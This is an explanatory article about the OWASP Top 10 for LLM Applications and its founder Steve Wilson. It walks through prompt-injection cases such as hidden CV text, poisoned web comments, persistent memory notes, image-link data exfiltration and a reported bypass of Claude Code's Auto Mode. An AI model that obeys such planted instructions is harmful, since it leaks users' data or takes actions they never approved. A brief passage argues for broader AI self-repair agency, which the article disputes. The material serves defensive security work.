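# Steve Wilson and the OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications

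## Who Steve Wilson is and how the list was made

The OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications is a ranked list of the main security risks in software built on large language models, with advice on reducing each one. Steve Wilson, a software executive, started it in 2023 and has helped lead it since. His book, *The Developer's Playbook for Large Language Model Security* (2024), covers the same subject at greater length. The current edition of the list dates from August 2026.

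A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts what text should come next. In a June 2023 interview on The Application Security Podcast, *OWASP Top Ten for LLMs*, Wilson compared it to a phone's autocorrect, scaled up enormously. An LLM application is any software, such as a shop's customer-service chatbot, that sends text to an LLM and uses what comes back. An agent is an LLM application in which the model calls tools and takes several steps towards a goal. The shop's chatbot is an agent if it can look up an order, decide that the customer deserves a refund and issue it.

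OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit whose volunteers publish free guidance on software security. Its original Top 10 listed the most important flaws for web developers, most of whom then knew little about security. A typical one is SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form and the site runs them. Jeff Williams, an OWASP founder, wrote the first version in 2001 by Wilson's account, or in 2003 according to an article at the Cloud Security Alliance. Wilson said on the podcast that once developers had an agreed set of problems, trainers could teach it and toolmakers could automate the search for it. He wanted the same for language models.

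### A late arrival in security

Wilson spent most of his career building infrastructure. He was an early member of the Java team at Sun Microsystems, worked on the Solaris operating system and Oracle's database, and held senior posts at Oracle and Citrix. His first security job was at Contrast Security, which sells tools for finding flaws in applications. He had been its chief product officer for two and a half years when he started the list.

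Wilson told The Application Security Podcast that an experience at his previous employer had interested him in the subject. A security team with a fresh budget bought new scanners and ran them on a cloud product he was responsible for, producing a thousand tickets in a day. The vice-president of engineering told him that just sorting the tickets would probably take ninety days, and the product plan did slip by about a quarter. Almost none of the reported problems were real. This may help explain why he aimed the list at developers and wanted it short.

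### The ChatGPT draft

Wilson describes how he made the first draft in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, the second chapter of his O'Reilly book. In spring 2023 he found plenty of research on the security of AI in general but very little organised work on language models. He collected papers and blog posts and used ChatGPT to summarise them. Then he gave ChatGPT a few entries from the web list and asked it to write a Top 10 for language models in a similar format.

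He sent the result to his colleague Williams, Contrast's chief technology officer, without mentioning that ChatGPT had generated most of it. He wanted to know whether the list looked new and worth pursuing, and Williams encouraged him to go on. Wilson recalled on the podcast that Williams had called it better than what most people start with and said Wilson should submit it to OWASP. He also said on the podcast that he had written the list himself, "just for fun". Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future* likewise reported in 2023 that he had worked on it alone over one weekend. The account of ChatGPT's role comes from the book.

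How much of the machine's draft survived? ReversingLabs, a software security company, printed its ten items in 2023:

- prompt injection (input that makes a model behave in ways the developer did not intend)
- data leakage
- inadequate sandboxing
- unauthorised code execution
- server-side request forgery, where an attacker gets a server to make requests on the attacker's behalf
- overreliance on the model's output
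- inadequate AI alignment
- insufficient access controls
- improper error handling
- poisoning of training data

Several of these are web-security headings applied to language model applications, much as one would expect from a model asked to imitate the web list. The volunteers who took over the draft replaced half of it within five weeks. By version 1.0 only four items were still clearly recognisable: prompt injection, data leakage (renamed sensitive information disclosure), overreliance and training data poisoning. Request forgery and code execution were no longer separate entries. The group now treated them as possible results of an application passing a model's output to another program without checking it. This analysis is better than the draft's because developers can see from it where to put the check.

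### Eight weeks to version 1.0

Wilson announced on 23 May 2023 that OWASP's board had just approved the project. In his launch post (OWASP, 2023), he argued that much had been written about threats to language models, but coders had no single vetted resource. He also argued that applications using these models raised problems that OWASP's list for web applications did not cover. The kick-off call was on 31 May.

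Wilson had guessed that 10 or 15 people in the world would care. About 170 joined the call, and within days the working group had 260 members. They gave themselves eight weeks because, Wilson said on the podcast, companies were rushing language-model features to market, and a list planned for the following year would have described a different technology. He told ReversingLabs that the hard part would be getting more than 200 experts from different disciplines to agree on ten items.

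One dispute was over what counts as a vulnerability. Some entries in the draft resembled those on other OWASP lists but depended heavily on human behaviour. Overreliance is the obvious example, because the software may work exactly as designed while the person using it believes a wrong answer. Wilson returned to this problem some months later in an interview reposted by Malware News. He said that a program either is or isn't open to SQL injection, but every language model takes in untrusted text, so the question is how vulnerable it is.

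The group brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 distinct threats, and cut these to ten over several rounds of voting. A sub-team then worked through each entry and put it out for public review. Each sub-team had at least 12 people, according to the release candidate from OWASP (2023). John Sotiropoulos of the core group told Infosecurity Magazine that they set the order by weighing each vulnerability's sophistication and its relevance to how people use these tools. They considered prompt injection the most important because developers face it with any model, while a flaw in plugin design affects only those who use plugins.

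OWASP (2023) published version 1.0 of the list on 1 August, just under nine weeks after the kick-off. By then the project had nearly 500 experts, more than 125 of whom contributed actively. They based the list solely on their own judgment. Wilson said in 2026 that the risks had been purely theoretical when the group first listed them.

### The later editions

The group has revised the list three times since.

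- 16 October 2023, version 1.1. Ads Dawson of the AI company Cohere led a light revision. OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023) counts 35 suggestions from the community, all of which the team addressed, and a first diagram of where the risks arise in a typical application.
- 17 November 2024, the 2025 edition. Dawson led the work on the list while Wilson ran the project as a whole. It was the first full revision, and it began with a survey.
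- 3 August 2026, the 2026 edition. Wilson led it with Rock Lambros, again after a survey. For the first time the team tested the contributors' vote against a record of real incidents.

The survey for the 2025 edition drew more than 100 responses, about three quarters of them from newcomers or from followers who were becoming active. Respondents were most concerned about data privacy. They also asked for help with safety and bias, which surprised Wilson because application security teams had not handled these issues before. He had also hoped to base the new edition on data, as other OWASP lists do. But the obvious source, the public catalogue of software flaws known as CVE, described flaws in terms that did not suit the risks of language models.

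The 2025 edition still relied on votes. Under the timetable that OWASP (2024) published in April, members would vote on the existing entries, propose new ones, vote on those, merge the surviving entries and then rank them, with some data analysis at the ranking stage. Publication slipped from 1 October to mid-November. The contents reflected what the community asked for as well as what was dangerous. In its press release, OWASP (2024) said that the community had asked for guidance on retrieval (having an application look up documents and hand them to the model) and that an entry on leaks of the hidden instructions developers give a model was "highly requested". Such requests are decent evidence that practitioners are unsure what to do, but weaker evidence that attackers are doing harm.

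A larger organisation grew around the list. In March 2025 OWASP renamed the whole effort the OWASP Gen AI Security Project, made the list one initiative within it, and promoted the project to "flagship" status, which requires a vote of OWASP's global board (OWASP, 2025). The project has since published a separate Top 10 for agents.

### Wilson's roles and his advocacy

Wilson is now chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, which sells software for detecting intruders in company networks. Sources differ on his title at OWASP. ReversingLabs called him founder and co-chair of the project in August 2026, and many biographies agree. OWASP's latest release, dated 2 September 2026, lists him as founder of the Top 10 and board member, and lists Scott Clinton, his former co-chair, as chair. OWASP's profile page *Scott Clinton* still lists Clinton as co-chair, so the change may be recent or the page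 out of date. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* names Wilson and Lambros as project leads for the 2026 edition.

Much of Wilson's influence comes from repeating his message in different places. His book, which ends with a six-step checklist for developers, won an award from Cyber Defense Magazine. He writes a LinkedIn newsletter, and SC Media, TechRadar and Dataversity have author pages for him. He also often appears on podcasts and gives talks. According to his Sessionize speaker page, his talk at the 2024 RSA Conference, a large security industry event, was voted a "Top Session".

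The project reports growing from 5,500 members in November 2024 to nearly 8,000 in March 2025 and over 30,000 in September 2026. The last figure counts members on LinkedIn, where joining takes a click, so it measures the project's audience. OWASP counted far fewer contributors, just over 600 experts in 2025. The 2026 edition had more than 10,000 downloads in its first 48 hours.

Wilson has said a little about regulation, mostly in 2023. He told Infosecurity Magazine that he wanted the list to become a foundation for regulators and standards bodies, and the US Department of Health and Human Services had already cited a draft of it. He was pleased with the European Union's AI Act, then still a bill, because it seemed to target how people use the technology rather than "brittle details" such as model size. He was less enthusiastic about OpenAI, whose staff he thought brilliant at AI but less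 experienced in building software for large companies. On the podcast, he predicted that AI would eliminate some jobs and that the line between AI safety and AI security would blur. His examples of safety problems were biased output and the difficulty of deleting someone's data from a trained model. His other public views concern application security.

### Who pays, and who sells

Nearly everyone at the centre of this work has a commercial interest in the security market. Wilson began the list while at Contrast, and said on the podcast that the company was "absolutely" looking at tools for these vulnerabilities, but that nobody could build them properly until somebody had written down what to look for. His current employer, Exabeam, is also a security vendor. According to his OWASP profile on the page *Core Team Member*, Lambros is director of AI standards and governance at Zenity, another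 security vendor, and runs his own consultancy.

Since November 2024 the project has taken sponsorship from vendors, which OWASP said was because the foundation's own support was limited. The first 11 sponsors included Palo Alto Networks, Snyk, HiddenLayer, Lakera and Prompt Security, and the project invited others to join by promising a better reputation as a "thought leader". F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo joined in 2026. Some sponsors also help to write the guidance. Itamar Golan, chief executive of Prompt Security, sat on the core team for the 2025 edition, and PromptArmor said it contributed its threat intelligence to the list. The project also runs a directory of commercial AI security products, which OWASP called vendor-neutral in a February 2026 newsletter.

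None of this shows that anyone bought an entry. Most people who defend language-model applications for a living work for companies that sell something, and a list written without them would draw on less expertise. Open membership, public review and the number of competing firms make it hard for any one vendor to steer the outcome. They do less to counter the vendors' shared interest in having customers see these risks as serious and as needing new products. A reader can fairly give more weight to advice that requires only design work, such as restricting what a model can access, than to advice that leads to a purchase.

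## Handling untrusted text: prompt injection and model output

Securing an LLM application begins with finding its trust boundaries, the points where data must be checked because it passes between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. This is fairly quick in an ordinary web application, where anything from outside is untrusted and the program's own output is mostly safe because the developer wrote the code that produces it. In Security Boulevard's *Understanding the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, Wilson said in 2023 that a user's prompt is obviously untrusted, but that developers should also treat everything coming out of the chatbot as untrusted.

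In the What's the BUZZ? episode *Secure Your LLM Against Common Vulnerabilities*, Wilson gave two reasons to treat a model's output as untrusted. An attacker may have manipulated the model through its prompt or training data, and even without an attack, a model still produces false statements. The program receiving the output can't detect which has happened, so it needs to apply the same checks every time.

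Along with the user's message, an application may give the model the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved documents, tool results and notes from earlier sessions. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026), a guide from a company that sells security training, recommends listing all these inputs and identifying which ones outsiders can write to. An attacker could put instructions in any of those. A shop's chatbot, for example, might read product reviews or the delivery note on an order, which a developer could easily forget to count as input.

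### Why prompt injection works

SQL injection works when a program pastes a user's text into a database command, because the database then runs that text as part of the command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with placeholders and supplies the user's text separately, so the database treats the text only as a value to store or look up.

Language models have no such separate channel. An application typically produces an answer like this:

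1. The developer writes instructions, for example to answer questions about the shop's products politely.
2. The application joins these to the user's message and any documents it has fetched, making one long sequence.
3. Software cuts the sequence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. All of them go into the context window, the stretch of text the model can take into account at once.
4. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

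The last step doesn't enforce any difference between the developer's tokens and a stranger's. The developer can label the fetched text as data, but the label is just more tokens. Models usually follow the developer's instructions because training has made that the likely continuation. A sentence in a fetched document can make a different continuation more likely, and then the attack succeeds. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs (2026) that, because there is no equivalent of the parameterised query, every mitigation "lowers probability without reaching zero".

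Prompt injection is direct when the user supplies the input. In Wilson's example, an early version of ChatGPT refused to list websites offering pirated software, then listed them when the user asked which sites to avoid. That request contained no suspicious code or special characters that a filter could have matched. Getting a model to break its safety rules this way is called jailbreaking, which OWASP counts as a form of direct injection.

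In indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in material that the user neither wrote nor saw. Wilson described demonstrations in which a job applicant hides invisible text in a CV, and a recruiter's screening program treats it as an instruction to recommend the candidate. The recruiter does nothing unusual, and the applicant needs no account on the system. Indirect injection is usually more serious for a business than direct injection because the attacker gains whatever access the user has.

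The 2026 edition defines the input more broadly. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a summary by a company that sells testing tools for these applications, instructions can now arrive in images, audio, video or tool output, even if a person cannot see or read them. A filter that inspects only text will miss words hidden in a picture. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from another security vendor, describes this route as mostly undefended.

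The edition also covers injections that persist. Some assistants save notes between sessions, and a successful injection can add a note containing the attacker's instruction. Every later session that loads the note starts with that instruction in the context window. An injection can also persist in a store of documents that the application searches. Closing the conversation doesn't end the attack, so developers have to treat even the assistant's own saved notes as untrusted text.

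### Wilson's change of view

Wilson told ReversingLabs in 2026 that when the list first appeared, prompt injection had seemed comparable to SQL injection, a problem a team could largely avoid with enough care. He said that proved false, and that most people in the field now think prompt injection is unavoidable. Model makers keep making their models more resistant, but he thinks attackers are improving faster.

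His interviews from 2023 suggest a smaller change. In June of that year he told The Application Security Podcast that prompt injection had as much in common with phishing as with SQL injection, because the attacker tries to trick the model into handing something over. Companies have trained their staff against phishing for 20 years without ending it, and he doubted that training a model would work any better. He had hoped that someone in the new working group would know how to prevent prompt injection, but nobody did, and he expected mitigations rather than a solution. A few months later he called SQL injection "well solved" and said prompt injection was different. His 2026 recollection may describe the field's mood in 2023 better than it describes his own position.

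Wilson's idea of a good defence changed. In 2023 he thought the most promising approach was to have a separate, narrowly trained model screen incoming text for injections, perhaps with several such models voting. He also suggested tight limits on prompt length and the number of attempts, and some limits on output. Most of this was meant to stop an attack from reaching the main model or working on it. In OWASP's September 2026 announcement of the new edition, he told developers to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and to put enforceable controls around what it can access and do.

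In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency with no product to sell, reached much the same conclusion in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A technical director from outside the project, he had noticed that security professionals with a background in web applications often assume the two kinds of injection are alike. He considers this dangerous because the defences are different. Databases process commands and data in different ways, so a fix can enforce the separation. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because inside it, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'".

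David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, the security term for a privileged program that is tricked into misusing its access for someone who lacks it. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", which leaves a risk that the organisation has to manage. If the system can't tolerate that risk, he adds, it may not be a good use for a language model.

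This is good support for Wilson's later view, but not proof. David C is reasoning from how current models work, and he says only that there is a good chance prompt injection will never have a complete fix. Someone may yet build a model that keeps instructions and data apart. David C also points out that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, and that safer defaults became common only after years of breaches. He fears a similar wave as companies add language models to most of their software.

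### What filters and training achieve

Current defences mostly try to detect injections, train models to prioritise the developer's instructions, or mark which text is data. David C thinks these techniques can make attacks harder. For example, Microsoft found that marking data makes injections less likely to succeed. David C has less faith in blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword the same request endlessly, and he warns against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

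HackerDNA reports that the 2026 edition opens its advice on prevention by stating that no reliable method exists. The guide also objects that if a second model is used to check the first, an attacker can manipulate the second one too. That is a fair criticism of Wilson's 2023 proposal, but the attacker would have to get past both models, which still makes a successful attack less likely.

Recent test results are more encouraging. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, the security firm Gray Swan found that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios where the model controlled a web browser. That result depended on Auto Mode, an additional safeguard that checks the agent's actions.

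Anthropic then hired an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack its coding agent, Claude Code. The developer Simon Willison, who has written about prompt injection since 2022, reported in August 2026 that none of 720 attempts, based on 72 scenarios Anthropic had not seen, succeeded against three recent models running in Auto Mode. Cat Wu of Anthropic had already told him the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack".

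If that result held up, "death and taxes" would be too pessimistic. But even if the 720 attempts were independent random trials, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. The attempts were also not a random sample of real attacks, because a real attacker looks for whatever the testers left out. Willison wanted more independent confirmation for this reason, and could think of an attack that he doubted Auto Mode would catch. Nineteen days later, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that got past the safeguard, with a success rate he put at 80%.

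How much protection a low success rate gives depends on how much harm one success can do. At Gray Swan's 2.0%, an attacker who could make 15 attempts on each of a thousand similar targets would expect to get into about 20. That may be tolerable for a chatbot whose worst failure is a rude reply, but not for an assistant that can move money. The developer of such an assistant also has to limit what the model is able to do.

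Monitoring also helps, but logs are more likely to reveal an attacker's failed attempts than the one that works. David C recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs, including its calls to other software, because attackers usually need several tries and the failed ones may be visible. RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026) points out that a model acting on a planted instruction produces no error, only a fluent, confident answer that most monitoring systems count as healthy.

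### From the web page to the screen

Since some injections will get through, developers also have to control where the model's output goes. Improper output handling means passing that output to a browser, database, terminal or other program without checking it. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* compares this to giving users indirect access to extra functions, because anyone who can influence the prompt can influence what the next program receives. Its central advice, the same as in the 2023 entry, *LLM02*, is that developers should treat the model like any other user, validate what it sends to other programs, and encode what it shows to people.

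This invented example is loosely based on one of OWASP's scenarios. A customer logs in to an online shop and asks its support assistant to summarise a manufacturer's web page about a coffee machine. Somebody has left instructions in the page's comments section for any AI that reads them. The text crosses four boundaries on its way to the customer's screen.

1. From the web page to the shop's application. The application should fetch pages only from permitted addresses, discard scripts and invisible text, and limit the length. A comment in plain English will still get through.
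2. From the application to the model. The application can mark the page as data and run a detector over it, which lowers the odds of a successful injection. It should also leave out anything the task doesn't need. The model can't reveal another customer's address if nobody has given it one.
3. From the model back to the application. The application should check that the answer looks like a summary, meaning plain text of reasonable length, with links only to approved sites. It should reject anything else.
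4. From the application to the browser. Here the application should encode the answer. Browsers treat certain characters, such as angle brackets, as the start of markup, which can include a script to run. Encoding replaces those characters with codes that the browser displays as ordinary text.

Suppose the shop skips the last two checks. The comment gets the model to put a script in its summary, and the application inserts the summary into the page unchanged. Because the script arrives in the shop's page, the browser runs it with the same access as the shop's own code. The script could read the customer's order history or submit a new delivery address in the customer's name. This is cross-site scripting, a flaw that web developers knew well long before language models. A developer can easily reintroduce it here by thinking of the summary as the shop's own words.

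If the shop encodes the answer, the customer sees a strange line of code in the summary, but the browser doesn't run it. The injection has still succeeded, since the model wrote what the attacker wanted, but the defence works because browsers, unlike language models, handle markup and text by separate rules. Developers therefore have something close to the parameterised query on the output side. OWASP's 2025 entry also recommends a strict content security policy, which is a list of the places from which the browser may load scripts and images. This gives some protection if a developer forgets to encode an answer.

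Encoding doesn't make the summary true. The same comment might lead the model to give a false customer support number, which would pass all four checks as harmless text. OWASP covers false but believable output separately, under misinformation.

### Terminals and automatic fetching

The right safeguard depends on where the model's output is going. Encoding text for a web page does not make it safe in a database query, where OWASP recommends using parameterised queries. Improper output handling fell to tenth place in the 2026 edition, but the entry now covers more destinations.

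Many programmers run their tools, including AI coding assistants, in a text window called a terminal. Terminals respond to escape sequences, short runs of control characters that change the colour of the text or move the cursor. If a model's output contains these sequences and the application prints it unfiltered, the terminal acts on them. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that they can clear the screen or display fake prompts, and in some terminals can run code. A fake prompt might lead a programmer to approve a request that seems to come from a trusted tool. The application should remove control characters before it prints the model's output. Some code editors interpret the same sequences, so output shown there needs the same filtering.

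The other new case is software that fetches links automatically. Many chat windows load images from any web address in the model's answer. An attacker who has manipulated the model can make it write an image address that points to the attacker's server and includes private data from the conversation. When the window requests the image, it sends that data to the attacker without the user clicking on anything. Encoding the text for display isn't enough if the window still loads the image. Applications can prevent this by loading images only from an approved list of addresses.

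Willison described a flaw of this kind in May 2026. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork allowed agents to send email to the user's own inbox without approval. These emails could contain external images, which triggered requests to outside websites when the user opened the message. A successful injection could use those requests to leak download links for the user's files.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began reaching ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits the outgoing requests that such attacks depend on. OpenAI says the mode doesn't keep injections out of the material ChatGPT reads, and that they can still affect an answer. Willison approved of it because it relies on fixed rules rather than on another AI that an attacker might manipulate. He also inferred from it that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head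 of security, said the mode is for people at higher risk and that they lose some functionality by using it.

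## Limiting what the model can do: excessive agency and the book's checklist

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode protects people by taking abilities away from ChatGPT. Developers can do the same in their own LLM applications. OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. The resulting damage may start with a prompt injection, an ambiguous request or a mistake by the model.

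OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* lists three causes, with cases like these:

- Too many functions. A developer wants an agent to read documents from a shared store and installs a third-party tool that can also edit and delete them.
- Too many permissions. A tool that only needs to look things up connects to the database through an account that can also add, change and delete records.
- Too much autonomy. An application deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

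Functions, which a tool offers to the model, are easy to confuse with permissions, which determine what other systems let the tool do. If a developer removes the delete function but leaves the tool connected through an account with full permissions, an attacker who finds a flaw in the tool can still delete everything.

OWASP's main example is an assistant that summarises a user's email, using a mail tool that can also send messages. An attacker emails the user a message containing instructions for the assistant, which then searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. The developer could have prevented this by choosing a tool that can only read mail, giving the assistant a login that allows only reading, or requiring the user to press "send" on every message.

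Excessive agency was on OWASP's list in 2023, although some summaries treat it as a more recent addition. A web reference page called *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, for example, counts it among the new entries of 2025. OWASP's *LLM08*, the 2023 entry, has the same three causes as the 2025 entry and almost the same email attack, except that the attacker only uses the mailbox to send spam. The 2025 entry adds a compromised agent as a possible source of bad instructions. According to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that tests clients' systems by attacking them, the advice changed little again in 2026, although the entry rose from sixth place to third.

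### Assume the model will be fooled

The 2026 edition opens with the principle behind this advice. ReversingLabs reports that the edition's leaders tell developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can manipulate, and instead to build the surrounding system so that nothing critical breaks when someone manipulates the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) adds that OWASP considers this the most effective approach to prompt injection. Developers therefore have to restrict what the model may do and what its output may reach.

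Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and authorisation software, told ReversingLabs that the previous edition still reflected some hope that a model would resist being fooled. He would now spend less on hardening the model's inputs and more on limiting what it can reach. His company profits from that advice, but his reasoning doesn't depend on its products. A database can apply a fixed rule to every request, whereas a model's response to hostile text is probabilistic. Filters are still useful because they reduce the number of attacks that the other defences have to stop.

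Cybersecurity agencies from the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued similar guidance in May 2026, which Trent (2026) summarises in *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. They advise organisations to start agents on low-risk tasks, give them minimal privileges, have people oversee them and limit how far any damage can spread.

The project's leaders say they can now support containment with evidence instead of asking practitioners to take it on faith. The incident record can show that agents with too much access have caused harm, but only a comparison of similar systems with and without the controls could show how many of those incidents a tighter design would have prevented. For now, the case for containment rests mainly on the argument that a model can't misuse access it doesn't have.

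### Wilson's four controls

Wilson turned the principle into four recommendations in a September 2026 column for Unite.AI. Constantin (2026) summarised them in a Next Web article, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, and called them "unglamorous". Most are design work that a team could do without buying a product.

**Read-only tools instead of general connectors.** A general connector lets the model do most of what a service allows, such as reading, writing, deleting and sharing files. A read-only tool prevents unwanted changes, whether from an attacker or the model's own mistake. It doesn't prevent leaks, because an agent that can read a private file may still reveal it through another route, such as the automatically loaded images described earlier.

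Limiting a model in this way means building narrow tools, which takes work, and it makes the model less useful. *Agentic Email*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, applies Willison's idea of a "lethal trifecta": an agent is especially dangerous if it has private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Taking away an email agent's ability to send messages removes the third condition. The article describes the resulting agent as "far less capable" but suggests that safety may require this.

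The application can make requests under the user's own limited identity. It passes on proof of who the user is, and the database or file store applies that person's permissions. This stops an ordinary user from reaching other people's data through an agent with a more powerful account. Hayes adds that the agent's credential should expire quickly and that the organisation should be able to revoke it.

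The systems behind the agent have to support separate permissions for each user, and many older ones are designed for a single account for the whole application. Overnight jobs have no user present whose identity the agent could use. The control also achieves little when the user is an administrator. An organisation can follow both Wilson's advice and the government guidance, which recommends treating agents as distinct actors. Its logs can record which agent made a request and for which user, while the database allows only what that user is permitted to do.

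**A policy check can sit between the model and other systems.** The model proposes an action, and separate software compares it with fixed rules before anything happens. If a shop's assistant can issue refunds, for example, the rules could limit them to £50, to the current customer's orders, and to the card used for payment. This stops harmful requests that the agent's permissions alone would allow. In its 2025 entry, OWASP says that every request should be checked this way and that the model should not decide whether its own action is allowed.

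Someone has to write these rules and keep them up to date, and they can't ensure that a permitted £40 refund is the one the customer wanted. A strict rule will also sometimes block legitimate work, and even vendors are cautious about blocking. Wilson's co-lead, Rock Lambros, writes in a post for Zenity that its product at first only detects violations, and customers switch on blocking for each policy. OWASP now also hosts the Agent Control Standard, donated by an outside party, which is meant to help organisations enforce rules while an agent is running.

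**Human approval for actions that are hard to reverse** protects against a single bad decision that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file or paying a stranger, but it takes people's time and attention. The 2023 entry recommended approval for all actions, and the 2025 entry narrowed this to high-impact ones. If a hypothetical agent took 2,000 actions a day and each review took 30 seconds, checking them all would take nearly 17 hours. If only 40 were hard to reverse, checking those would take 20 minutes.

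People also approve things they shouldn't, especially after a long run of harmless requests. The approval screen should show the exact recipient, amount or file, taken from the proposed action. If it shows only the model's explanation, an attacker who has manipulated the model can use that explanation to mislead the reviewer.

### A worked example: 100,000 customer records

A hypothetical shop has 100,000 customers and an assistant that answers questions about their orders. In the first design, the assistant uses an account that can read and edit every customer's record. In the second, it can access only the record of the customer it is serving.

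The second design works only if the restriction is enforced outside the model. The application takes the customer's number, say 4,182, from the login, attaches it to each database request, and gives the model no way to change it. If the model supplied the number instead, an injected instruction could make it request data for customer 4,183.

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a product review. Over a week, 500 customers ask about the product, and the instruction has an independent 2% chance of succeeding in each conversation. The attacker can expect ten successes.

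| Design | Records one success can read | Records one success can change | Records the attacker can expect to read in the week |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Access to all records | 100,000 | 100,000 | Almost certainly all 100,000 |
| Current customer only | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Current customer, read-only | 1 | 0 | 10 |

If the assistant has full access, the attacker needs only one success, and the chance of getting at least one in 500 conversations is over 99.99%. A filter that cut the success rate from 2% to 0.2% would still leave the attacker about a 63% chance of reaching the whole database. With the confined assistant, the same filter would reduce the expected loss from ten records to one. Filtering is therefore more valuable once the developer has limited what a successful attack can do.

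A rate limit would help the first design a little. At 20 records a minute, copying all 100,000 would take about three and a half days, which would give the shop time to notice. OWASP says rate limits and logging can reduce damage, but doesn't count them as prevention.

The confined design may be no better for the ten customers. The attacker may learn their addresses and purchases and, if the assistant can edit records, redirect their parcels. The assistant can also still give them a false support number. Hayes told ReversingLabs that restricting a fooled agent to one record has "turned a breach into a log entry". That fairly describes the shop's position compared with losing the whole database, but the customer has still lost private information.

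The advice to use the user's own identity also leaves a gap in this example. If the user is a support worker who may open any customer's record, an assistant working under that identity can reach all 100,000 records. The shop would have to restrict the assistant further, for example to the record of the customer whose support request is open.

### Maccherone's objection

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, thinks cutting an AI system's agency can make it less secure. "The cure for excessive agency is more agency", he told ReversingLabs, provided it has the right target. He said a system can repair itself only if the AI has enough freedom to find and fix faults, with people giving high-level direction. In his view, a restricted system would be less capable and keep more of its security gaps.

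He agrees with containment in principle but expects most security professionals to misread it as a call for another approval step or policy engine. He thinks these controls suit traditional software, which a team can review before release because the code stays the same. An agent generates its behaviour anew on each run, so nobody can approve that behaviour in advance. He would rather invest in feedback that detects a failure quickly, identifies the cause and lets the system adapt to prevent a repeat. He compares this to site reliability engineering, the practice of keeping large online services running by measuring their failures and learning from them.

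He is right that a team can't foresee everything an agent will do, but permissions don't depend on that foresight. The shop's database can reject a request for another customer's record whatever led the agent to make it, including an attack nobody has thought of.

Feedback also comes too late for some kinds of harm. A shop can restore an edited address from a backup, but it can't undo the leak once an attacker has read one. There may also be no feedback at all, because a successful injection often produces no error. An attacker who fools a self-repairing agent may even gain the power to change the system's defences. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) argues that a component can't limit its own damage and that the same model shouldn't both write code and check it, because it would miss the same mistakes both times. A separate check is sensible whoever provides it, though Mend.io does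 sell independent checking.

Maccherone's objection is strongest against approval steps, which can slow an agent down without making anyone safer. It is weaker against narrow permissions, which need no attention once they are in place. A team can also give an agent wide freedom where mistakes do little harm. It might let the agent search for faults and rewrite code in an isolated copy of the system that contains invented customer data, then test the proposed repair separately before releasing it. Restrictions on the live system would also improve the feedback, because when a shop assistant is refused a record it has no need to read, the team gets a clear signal that something has gone wrong.

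### Where the agentic list begins

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Lambros explains that the LLM list treats the model as a component inside an application, and that developers should also use the agentic list once the model becomes an actor with tools and memory.

CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* gives an easy to remember but oversimplified division: the LLM list covers what a model says, and the agentic list covers what a system does. Excessive agency concerns actions, yet it ranks third on the LLM list. The 2026 edition also covers injections that persist in memory between sessions, which CyberSaint assigns to the agentic list.

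The agentic list gives more detail on failures that develop over several steps or between several agents. Its first entry, agent goal hijack, covers attackers who redirect an agent's objective through documents, emails, tool results or messages from other agents. Later entries cover insecure communication between agents, failures that spread from one agent to the next, and rogue agents.

Suppose one agent reads suppliers' emails and another places and pays for orders. An attacker's email leads the first to report that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the second pays the new account, even though each agent has only the access its job requires. To prevent the theft, the company has to treat the first agent's report as untrusted and confirm the new account with the supplier through a separate channel.

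Mend.io suggests asking whether a component can call tools, whether it remembers anything between sessions, and what it can write to. Those questions are more useful than asking whether a product counts as an "agent". Both lists apply to a shop assistant that can issue refunds.

### The RAISE checklist

Wilson's book ends with RAISE (Responsible Artificial Intelligence Software Engineering), a six-step checklist that goes beyond agency to cover the whole life of an application. The shop's assistant illustrates each step.

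1. Limit the domain. The shop builds an assistant for orders and products, not one that answers anything. A narrow purpose makes it easier to choose tools, write tests and recognise odd behaviour. The narrow choice of tools protects the shop better than an instruction to stay on topic, which an injection can override.
2. Balance the knowledge base. With too little information, the model is more likely to invent an answer, and with too much, it has more to leak. The assistant needs the returns policy and the product catalogue, but has no use for staff salaries.
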